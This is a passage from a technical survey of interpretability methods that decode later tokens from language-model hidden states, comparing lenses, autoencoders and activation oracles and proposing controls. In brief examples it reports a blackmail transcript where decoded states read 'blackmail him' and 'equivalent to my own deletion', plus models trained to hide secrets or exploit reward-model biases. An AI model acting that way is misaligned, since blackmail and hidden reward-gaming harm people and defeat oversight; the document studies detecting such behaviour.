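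$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Whitening shrinks the directions in which states vary a lot for every word, so the template emphasizes what is distinctive about states that precede $w$. To read a new state, the method projects it onto all the templates at that layer and ranks the words.

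Stein's identity, which Yan and colleagues used to explain the J-lens, also connects it to the template lens. Let $g(h)$ be the probability that $w$ comes next, given the state $h$. If the states are Gaussian, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(h)(h-\mu)] = P(w)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

The second step holds because averaging the states, weighted by the probability of $w$, gives the mean of the states that precede $w$. Apart from the constant $P(w)$ and the small $\lambda$ term, the template is the average gradient of the word's probability, which is close to what the J-lens computes for a single token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions don't hold exactly in practice.

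On 126 two-step questions whose unstated intermediate word was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well at placing single-token words in its top ten, but its success fell sharply as the words got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping one concept for another in 112 pairs of prompts showed the same pattern. For example, replacing the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" template changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change.

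For single-token words, the two lenses were about equal. In this test, the template lens was slightly worse at reading and slightly better at swaps, but the reverse was true on an older set of 50 questions.

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, because both methods fit a linear predictor to the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding causal measurements would help. The template lens is also not especially good at predicting the next word. At the last layer, its top ten included the word the model wrote next only 67% of the time. A few irrelevant words also kept appearing near the top, so the team removed them from the list.

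The template lens targets the next word because each template comes from states immediately before a word. It covers tokens past offset 0 only up to the end of that word.

### Completing a phrase from its first token

Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens avoids the fixed list. An existing token lens, either the J-lens or the R-lens, first supplies likely opening tokens, such as "black". The model then completes each token into candidate phrases, using a prompt that also contains the original text.

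To score a candidate, the team inserts it into a fixed prompt containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence saying that the capital of France is Paris. They take the hidden states from the unrelated sentence, subtract the usual state at each position, and average the differences to get a vector for the concept. They then convert this vector to the layer being read and use the token lens to compare its direction with that of the original state.

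Generating candidates from the original text adds information that didn't come from the hidden state. In one example, the text describes the boundary around an object with gravity strong enough to trap light. A reader told that the phrase starts with "black" can guess "black hole" without the hidden state. Given the text and the correct first token, the models completed 89.9% of the target phrases exactly.

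The scoring stage partly makes up for this, because a candidate's score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to generate it. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the hidden state, the ranking changed sharply. So the text helps produce the list, but the hidden state strongly influences which phrase ranks first.

The test used 2,400 fill-in prompts and five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives percentages averaged over the models. A phrase counts as found if it reaches the top ten at any layer in a middle range chosen in advance.

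| Lens | Correct phrase among the candidates | Correct phrase in top ten | In top ten when the team adds it to the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |
| Template lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |

The template lens did worse mostly because its word list lacked some of the correct phrases, even though Gong and colleagues had tripled the list to 38,400 entries. When the correct phrase was among the candidates, the template lens and the J-lens version of Concept Lens both ranked it in the top ten about 84% of the time. However, the phrases on the template list may have been easier than average, because Concept Lens did better when every method had the correct phrase available.

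Concept Lens also takes much less compute and money to set up. Given an existing token lens, preparing Concept Lens for all 52 layers of one 27-billion-parameter model took 0.1 GPU-hours. Building the template list took 20 to 30 GPU-hours and at least $1,500 in text-generation fees.

### Oracle lens

The oracle lens produces phrases without a list or a first token. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 from two auxiliary models. They trained the first, the reconstructor, to map any phrase to the template vector it would have, and then froze it. They trained the second, the oracle, by reinforcement learning to read a hidden state and propose phrases $p_1,\dots,p_K$ whose vectors add up to that state as closely as possible:

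$$h \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, r(p_k), \qquad a_k \ge 0$$

Here $r(p_k)$ is the reconstructor's vector for phrase $p_k$. The main examples use ten phrases of four tokens each. On held-out responses by the model, the phrases explained on average only 31% of the variance in the whitened states, though this is a demanding measure because whitening gives every direction equal weight.

The phrases can be more informative than single tokens. In the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens returned "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and" at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off. In faulty code, it returned "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug.

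At most positions, the phrases read like a continuation of the text. After "for k" in a block of code, for example, the lens returned ", v in list(d.items()". But at periods, line breaks and other separators, they often read like commentary on the situation. In the blackmail transcript, the lens returned "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system will be wiped. When Gurnee and colleagues sampled the model's continuations from that position, they got only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

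They attribute the split to the hidden states, since the oracle's training did not distinguish separators from other positions. A fluent phrase from the oracle lens may not be a forecast, and its wording does not always show whether it is one, so a researcher has to compare it with what the model goes on to write.

Gurnee and colleagues expect the oracle lens to produce fewer invented details than methods that train the oracle and reconstructor together. Its reconstructor is frozen, so the oracle can't earn a reward by developing a private code with it. However, the reward constrains only the direction of each phrase's vector. If two phrases have nearly the same vector, the oracle can favor the one to which it assigns a higher probability as natural text, so specific details in the wording may come from the oracle.

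### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove most of the remaining restrictions. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads one hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the state. Training minimizes the squared error:

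$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \text{Rec}(z)\big\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{Verb}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable text.

Training from scratch gave nonsense, so the team first fine-tuned both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text passages. The descriptions explained 30–40% of the variance in the states after this stage and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. These values are not comparable with the oracle lens's 31%, because the team did not whiten the states.

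The summaries matter for using an NLA to read ahead because the instructions asked Claude to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer therefore learned from these summaries to write about expected text before it received any reward for accuracy, and Claude had seen the whole passage when it wrote them.

The effect is hard to rule out in the team's example. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The state may contain "rabbit", or it may contain only a carrot, a comic poem and the sound of "grab it", from which a competent writer could guess "rabbit". The descriptions also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

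To check this, the team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The team notes that the edited description contained "mouse", so the change may simply have promoted that word.

More systematic tests used five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly, as when one classification score rose from 83% to 86%. But a model that read the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks measure progress during training and not whether the NLA finds anything new.

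The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

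They acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the state contains and describe structure that isn't there. But they argue that it has less opportunity to do so than a model that reads the whole conversation, because the verbalizer reads only one state.

### Decoders that answer questions

Another group of decoders answers questions about hidden states. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) generated a dataset that pairs hidden states with questions and answers, and fine-tuned a language model on it. The answers are based on something known about the text that produced the states. For instance, if a system prompt tells a model to talk like a pirate, a question might be about the assistant's tone.

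Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to about 1 million training examples of three kinds:

- the questions about system prompts from *LatentQA*
- yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after a run of 1 to 20 hidden states

An activation oracle receives each hidden state $v_i$ in place of a word. The team adds the state to the oracle's own early-layer state $h_i$ at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

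$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Because part of the third task is predicting later tokens, the oracle is a kind of future-token lens. It differs in that it can read several states at once, writes a whole passage, and takes its targets from existing text. The model under study did not necessarily write that text, so the oracle can learn what usually follows such a passage instead of what this model would write. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with this task and with the *LatentQA* data. Its proposed fixes include training on text the model itself produced and supplying states from several layers.

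Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by 10%. Their oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle answered that users had chosen a phrase to be memorable as a brand name. The researchers found these inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because the question suggests a plausible answer. If a researcher asks whether the model is planning to mention a rabbit, a "yes" may come largely from the question.

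### Decoding the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole upcoming paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They compared two decoders on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

The continuation decoder needs no training. It copies the states from all layers at the break into an otherwise empty prompt, and the same model then generates up to 128 tokens. The autoencoder version uses SONAR, an existing pair of models that converts text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and back. A linear map, trained on the model's own paragraphs, predicts the SONAR vector of the next paragraph from the states at the break, and SONAR converts that vector into text.

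In the baselines, the same model writes with no information, with the first few tokens of the real paragraph, or with the full preceding text. The table compares the results with the original paragraph. The first column is the cosine similarity of text embeddings, and a language model judged the rest. Dashes mark values that the paper shows only in charts.

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity | Related subject or closer | At least basic shared details | At least some supporting facts |
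|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| First 5 tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| First 10 tokens | – | 51% | – | – |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the states contain about as much information as five or more tokens of the coming paragraph. But the autoencoder decoder was usually right about the general subject and almost never about supporting facts, as one would expect if the states contained little more than a topic. A decoder could produce a plausible paragraph about Mayan architecture from the document's topic alone, without any forecast of the next paragraph. None of the baselines tests this, because the one with no information isn't given the topic, and five tokens from the start of a paragraph may not reveal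 it. A paragraph written from the document's title would be a more informative comparison.

Another experiment shows that the states can distinguish the next topic from the current one. Pochinkov and colleagues applied the continuation decoder to Gemma-2-9B around breaks where the text changed subject. The decoded text's average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model mostly focuses on the current paragraph and forms its plan for the next one at the break. If the prompt had named both topics, as it did in a related experiment, attention could also have retrieved the second topic from the instructions at the break.

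They also trained a map to predict an outline of the whole response from the states just after the prompt. Of the decoded outlines, 54% matched the response at least moderately in subject, but only 24% had even minimal overlap in detail.

The paper defines planning as the presence of decodable information about later text, a much weaker standard than Hanna and Ameisen's. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex decoder may infer plans that aren't there.

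### Do the descriptions contain more than the input text?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether decoders reveal anything that the input text would not. They first repeated a common test in which the decoder reads the states for a subject, such as a country, and must name a related fact, such as its currency. They compared two decoders, one trained with *LatentQA* and one using Patchscopes, against the same model answering from the text alone.

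The text was enough to match or exceed the trained decoder's average accuracy. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy was 64% with the text, 64% with the trained decoder and 38% with Patchscopes. For a Ministral model of the same size, it was 68%, 61% and 27%, respectively.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the trained decoder on most of the questions. A decoder could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

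The confound is especially serious for reading ahead, where the target is usually the model's own continuation. If the decoder is a copy of the model and recovers the whole prompt from the states, it can continue the prompt exactly as the original would. Its forecast would then be perfect even if the states contained no information about later words.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, such as their home country and favourite food. The table gives the percent accuracy averaged over six such attributes.

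| Model that learned the facts | Type of facts | *LatentQA* decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | Attributes typical for the names | 33 | 23 |
| Model under study | Same attributes, shuffled | 4 | 12 |
| Model under study | Invented names and attributes | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Invented, larger set | 24 | 35 |
| Decoder only | Invented, larger set | 27 | 37 |

Accuracy fell sharply when the answers could no longer be guessed from the names. In the last two rows, the decoders did no better when the model under study had learned the facts than when it hadn't, which suggests that the answers came from the decoder. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful decoder would have scored zero in the last row. That is too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers and some guesses would be right by chance. Patchscopes was also marked correct if any of its many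 outputs contained the answer.

The hidden states may also account for some of the failures. In the test where both models had learned the facts, a simple linear probe trained on the states averaged only 25%, so the states may have contained little easily readable information about these attributes.

The strongest reply comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who tested activation oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one task, each model gave hints about a word, such as "gold" or "moon", that it had been trained never to state. The oracle had not been trained on states from any fine-tuned model, and the secret appeared neither in the prompt nor in the oracle's training. It still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%.

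These results show that a decoder can sometimes report what another model has learned. They are consistent with the zeros that Li and colleagues found, because the training and targets differed. Karvonen and colleagues used much more varied training, and performance generally improved as they added more kinds of data. A single word that governs all of a model's behaviour is also probably easier to find in its states than one fact about one of many people.

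NLAs offer a less clear-cut case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to a model with a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named these biases, or even the fictional study from which the model had learned about them, although the NLA's training text never mentioned the study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had already learned about the study and could have supplied the information itself instead of decoding it from the hidden states.

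The states also seem to have mattered. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer described some of the model's individual habits but not the scoring system's biases as a general phenomenon. Earlier research had likewise found no features for this concept at later layers. If the verbalizer were relying only on its own knowledge, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

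## Checking whether the decoder supplied the answer

A trained decoder can predict the right later word from word frequencies, common word pairs or the tokens it is given, without using the hidden state. Researchers can test for these sources one at a time, starting with simple predictors that need almost no compute.

### Predictors that never see the hidden state

The weakest predictor always returns the most common tokens. It requires only token counts, and a decoder that beats it has learned more than word frequencies. The counts should come from the same kind of text as the targets, so Ma and Rui built their frequency baseline from the models' own completions. The baseline also needs the same scoring rule as the decoder. Under a top-five score, a predictor that always lists the five most common tokens is right whenever the later token is a comma or "the". A decoder fails this control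 if its accuracy overlaps with the baseline's, or if it returns the same few tokens for every input, as the J-lens did with filler tokens in the GPT-2 replication.

A bigram table accounts for fixed pairs such as "New York" if it starts from the last token the decoder received. For a decoder that receives only the state at "in", the fair comparison is a table of the tokens that tend to come two places after "in". With three given tokens, the equivalent is a table of four-token sequences, but most of those are too rare to count reliably. At larger offsets, a better baseline is the model itself, run on the given tokens without the earlier text, which takes one short run per test position.

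### What the next-token distribution already implies

A state that predicts only the next token still carries some information about the token after it. The implied probability of a later word is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of each token's probability times the probability that the later word follows it. This sum is the basis of the marginalization that Mehra and colleagues used.

Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.8 as the next token after "in", and "York" follows "New" half the time. Then "New" alone contributes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ to the probability of "York" two tokens after "in", and other next tokens can only add to this. A decoder that gives "York" a probability of about 0.40 may therefore have read a state that contains no information about "York" beyond the prediction of "New".

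Accuracy scores don't show this. At 0.40, "York" is probably the top candidate, because the other 0.60 is spread over many tokens, so an exact-match score would count it as a complete success. The probabilities are more informative. If the decoder gave "York" 0.90, the state probably contained something else relevant, such as the fact that the text is about Madison Square Garden.

A bigram table can supply the probability that "York" follows each candidate. This requires no further runs of the model and shows what a decoder could achieve from the next-token distribution and common word pairs. Full marginalization gets the probability from the model instead, which requires one run per candidate. Each run reads the whole prompt again, so full marginalization is a demanding benchmark for a lens, but it doesn't test whether the lens used only the next-token forecast.

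The bigram version would also help interpret a result from *Future Lens*, where the soft prompt was more accurate when GPT-J was confident about the next token. The bigram version should also be more accurate in those cases, because one term dominates the sum. Comparing the two at each confidence level would show how much of the trend the bigram version explains.

### The same decoder with the wrong state

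In the mismatched-state control, researchers keep the trained decoder, the given tokens and the target word, but replace the hidden state with one from unrelated text. Any accuracy that remains can't have come from the original hidden state.

Suppose a soft prompt scores 48% with the right states and 35% with the wrong ones, while a bigram table scores 20%. The soft prompt beats the bigram table by 28 points, but 15 of those points remain when the state is wrong, so they come from the given tokens, the prompt and the model's upper layers. The right state adds the other 13 points, with a margin of error of about ±4 points for 1,000 test positions. The 35% is invented, but the other two scores are close to what Pal and colleagues measured on GPT-J.

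This control requires no training, only another pass over the test set. For a decoder that uses given tokens, it is probably the most informative control for the compute it takes. It is less informative for a linear map that receives only the state, because with the wrong state such a map can use almost nothing except word frequencies.

A wrong state can also lower the decoder's accuracy below what it would reach from the given tokens alone. For example, a state from a recipe may push the decoder toward cooking terms. Comparing against this control then overstates how much the right state helps. One remedy is to insert an average of many states. A more thorough one is to train a second decoder that never receives a state.

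The choice of replacement also determines what the control tests. A state from random text removes everything specific to the original, while a state from another text on the same topic keeps the topic. If the original state still does better than the same-topic one, the advantage must come from something more specific than the topic. This comparison would be useful for decoders that produce whole paragraphs, because they may have read only the topic from the state.

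### Control tasks and selectivity

The mismatched-state control shows how much a decoder relies on the state, but not whether the decoder read the later word from the state or learned to infer it from other information there. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this problem for probes, which are decoders trained to predict some property from a hidden state. Its main example was labelling each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

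In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random label, drawn from the same 45 labels as the real task and fixed across contexts. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
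|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it also learned nearly all the random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo's states encode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a way to interpret probe accuracy.

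Researchers could adapt this to a future-token lens by assigning each current token a random "later token" and training the decoder to predict it. A decoder that succeeds has enough capacity to memorize common continuations, though it may not have done so on the real task. This check requires training every decoder twice.

The control labels should match the shortcut that worries researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes everything else. At the layers in the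 main analysis, all 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled control. The average difference was 0.284 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The same kind of shuffle would work for future-token lenses. Researchers could collect all the positions where the next token is "New", shuffle the later tokens among them, and do the same for every other next token. A decoder trained on the shuffled data could still learn that "York" often follows "New", but not when it does. If it performed as well as the original decoder on real test data, the original probably used little information beyond the next token.

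Control tasks are harder to interpret for soft prompts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt as the probe and reports 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should be able to learn those labels from any representation. With a soft prompt, the frozen model does much of the computation, so a high control score may reflect the model's capacity to learn random labels rather than the prompt's.

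### Untrained models, new names and smaller decoders

Researchers can also train the same decoder on states from a model with random weights. This model has learned nothing about language, but its states still depend on the input tokens, so the decoder can learn common continuations from them. If the decoder does about as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, its success on the trained model is weak evidence of what training added.

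In the table above, for example, linear probes scored almost the same on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but random labels were much easier to learn from the untrained network's states. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words, while the probe on ELMo had to use something the model had learned.

The untrained-model control requires a second full set of hidden states and decoders. It also works only for decoders that don't use the model itself. A soft prompt uses the model's upper layers and a J-lens uses its gradients, so either would probably fail on an untrained model even if the hidden states contained the same information.

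*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how Pythia models change during training, uses an untrained model and two other controls. One is a probe that receives only the prompt's tokens and their counts, which tests whether the hidden state adds anything to a list of words. The other is a probe that receives random numbers in place of hidden states, which tests whether the probe can fit unrelated features. The study also notes that one of its measures gives an upper limit because it picks the best readout after scoring all the examples. A lens reported at the best of 28 layers benefits from similar selection. For a fair comparison, each control should also be reported at its best layer, or researchers should choose the layer on separate data.

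Testing on new documents does not guarantee that the answers are new. "New York City" appears so often that a random split will put it in both the training and test sets. A stricter test leaves whole names or topics out of training. If accuracy drops sharply on these, the decoder had probably memorized phrases. The vocabulary map needs a different test because it has separate weights for each output token, so it can't learn to return a token that was never a training target, whatever the state contains. For this decoder, researchers should leave out combinations of words but keep each word in other training examples. The state map reuses the model's unembedding, so researchers can test it on words that were entirely absent from training.

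Invented people and facts can help test whether a text-generating decoder supplied the answer itself, as in the tests by Li and colleagues. When the model under study had learned shuffled facts about the fictional people, the decoder's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, apparently because it was guessing from the names. Li and colleagues also suggest finding inputs on which the decoder and the model under study disagree, then checking whether the decoder changes its answer when it receives that model's states.

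For rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the second rhyme word from the line break and from later positions. If the probes had relied on general features of the poem, those at later positions should have been at least as accurate. But in Gemma-3-27B, the probe at the line break was up to 38 percentage points more accurate than the one at the first generated token. The gap was 11 points in the 1-billion-parameter version and indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

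This is good evidence that the line break has special information in the larger models, but that information could be the first rhyme word. A probe could learn from 1,000 training couplets that "night" is a common partner for "fright" and supply the second word itself. A table of common rhyme pairs would show how often that strategy works. Leaving whole rhyme families out of the training data would be a stricter test, provided the decoder can return words outside its training targets.

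Making the decoder smaller limits what it can memorize. In the table, restricting the linear probe to rank 10 (passing the state through only ten intermediate numbers) lowered its score by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control. Hewitt and Liang also got more selective part-of-speech probes by using fewer training examples. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

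The right decoder size depends on the task. A rank-10 vocabulary map for GPT-J would have about 545,000 weights instead of 206 million, but ten numbers may be too few to distinguish 50,400 tokens. Researchers should report results for several sizes. If real accuracy rises only when control accuracy also rises, memorization becomes a more likely explanation. This comparison requires several training runs. A small decoder may also fail only because it is too small.

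### The dispute over decoder strength

Not everyone agrees that decoders should be weak. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate one they can find. They define the goal as measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing the state $h$ reduces uncertainty about the target $Y$:

$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid h) \;\ge\; H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid h)$$

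Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $H_q(Y \mid h)$ is the average loss of a decoder $q$. No decoder can have a lower expected loss than the true uncertainty, so each one gives a lower bound on the information. The bound tightens as the decoder's expected loss falls, so a weak decoder may miss information that the states contain. On this view, learning a task from the states is the same as finding that the states encode it.

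Pimentel and colleagues also object to choosing probes for high selectivity. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorization is part of knowing a language.

The argument for simple decoders is that a state can preserve the whole input, and a powerful enough decoder can then learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang add that their more flexible probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, apparently by combining separate signs of a plural and a name. The linear probe made this error much less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the flexible probe was still more accurate overall, so relying on the simpler one carries a greater risk of misreading the states.

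Their own experiments show that the decoder that is best in theory may not be best with the data available. They compared multilingual BERT, a transformer whose word vectors depend on context, with fastText, whose word vectors are the same in every context. In six of the eleven languages, BERT's vectors seemed to contain slightly less information about parts of speech than fastText's. Their theory rules this out, because one can recover the word itself from BERT's vector. They attribute the result to limited training data.

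Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring the effort a decoder needs instead of limiting its size. Their measure is the length of a message that sends all the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A good decoder shortens the message, but the sender must also convey the decoder. In one version, both sides train a decoder on the first 0.1% of the labels, use it to encode the next portion, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. If the decoder needs many examples before it predicts well, the early portions take many bits to encode and the total message is long.

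On ELMo's lowest layer, probes predicted random labels more accurately (96.3%) than real parts of speech (93.7%). Yet the description length was 267 kilobits for the random labels and only 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real ones in all ten. Measuring description length by retraining on growing portions of the data roughly doubles the amount of training, so the method would be practical for most future-token lenses.

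How strong a lens's decoder should be depends on the claim. Showing that a state lacks information about later tokens requires a strong decoder. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives neural-network probes the hidden states from all layers and all positions so far, in a model trained on an artificial language of 32 tokens. The probes clearly beat random guessing only for the immediate next token. In principle, they can do anything a linear probe can, so their failure on later tokens is stronger evidence of absence than a linear probe's failure would be. But with limited data, a flexible probe can miss a pattern that a simpler one finds, and the paper warns that probe scores can be confounded.

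A simple decoder gives more convincing evidence than a complex one that information is readily available to the model. An attention head at a later position reads a normalized state through a linear map, so a linear decoder better approximates what the head can extract in one step.

### What the state adds to the next-token forecast

Neither side's advice settles what a lens should measure. The hidden state at "in" depends only on the text up to "in", so it can't hold more information about the future than that text does. If $Y_N$ is the token at offset $N$ and $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far, then

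$$I(Y_N;h) \le I(Y_N;x_{\le t})$$

When a model generates greedily, the text so far completely determines what it will write. If every text also produces a distinct hidden state, that state carries as much information about the continuation as the text does. This is the most general form of the text-inversion confound, and it means that the total information in a state is little evidence of whether the state contains a forecast.

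A more useful quantity is what the state adds to the model's next-token distribution, $P_t$. This is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y_N;h \mid P_t) = H(Y_N \mid P_t) - H(Y_N \mid P_t, h)$$

In the earlier example, the next-token distribution gave "York" a probability of 0.40, a loss of 1.32 bits. If a decoder that also receives the state gives "York" 0.90, the loss is 0.15 bits. The state reduces the loss by 1.17 bits at this position, and averaging these reductions over many positions estimates the conditional information. If the decoder uses given tokens, both losses should also be conditional on those tokens.

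Even this quantity becomes meaningless if the decoder is unlimited. For GPT-J, $P_t$ is a list of 50,400 probabilities whose exact values probably differ for every text. A perfect decoder could identify the text from them alone, so the state would add no information.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by measuring only the information that a chosen family of decoders can use, such as linear ones. They compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but only the original is useful to someone without the key. Their method can be applied to a future-token lens as follows:

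1. Choose a type of decoder and a simplified version of $P_t$, such as the probabilities of the top 50 tokens with the rest set to zero.
2. Train one decoder on this distribution, with zeros in place of the hidden state.
3. Train another on the distribution and the real hidden state.
4. Measure both losses on new text, and subtract the loss with the state from the loss without it.

A result near zero means that this type of decoder extracted nothing useful from the state beyond the next-token forecast. With too little data, the result can be negative. This check requires two decoders for each layer and offset.

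Both decoders need the next-token distribution $P_t$ as input because a middle-layer state may not contain all of it yet. Comparing a decoder that reads only the state with one that reads only $P_t$ would penalize the state for lacking information that later layers add. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar problem in the transformer RoBERTa. A simple comparison suggested that later layers held less information about parts of speech, but conditional probing showed that they had lost only the part already available from the word itself. The choice of comparison could likewise change which layer appears to work best for a future-token lens.

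### Controls for each type of lens

| Lens | Controls to ask for | Sign that the decoder supplied the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map to a later token | Frequency and bigram baselines, next-token distribution, control task, held-out names | It does no better than the next-token distribution implies, or fails on new names |
| Soft prompt or transplant with given tokens | Mismatched state, and the model run on the given tokens alone | Most of the accuracy remains with the wrong state |
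| Probe for a rhyme word | Table of rhyme pairs, other positions, held-out rhyme families | The table does equally well |
| Prediction head that reads the whole prompt | Frozen model, next-token distribution, a head trained without the state | The head does nearly as well without the state being studied |
| J-lens or R-lens | Frequency baseline, states from unrelated text, logit lens | The same words appear for unrelated states |
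| Lens for one attention head | Direct projection, outputs from unrelated text, average head output | The word appears regardless of what the head wrote |
| Decoder that writes phrases or answers questions | State from another text on the same topic, a model that reads only the text, invented facts, reworded questions | The same details appear without the right state |

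## Testing whether the model uses the later token

Even when controls show that a later word came from the hidden state, the model may not use that word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the J-lens work, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The state at a line break might contain a rhyme word because later computation will read it there, or only because a choice the model makes elsewhere leaves a trace.

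Gurnee and colleagues found that a word readable with the J-lens affected some tasks but not others. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model had to name the language, answer questions that depended on it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. The language's name appeared in J-lens readings about equally often in all four tasks. After the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

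A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke its lines at about the right length, so it must have tracked the length, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings.

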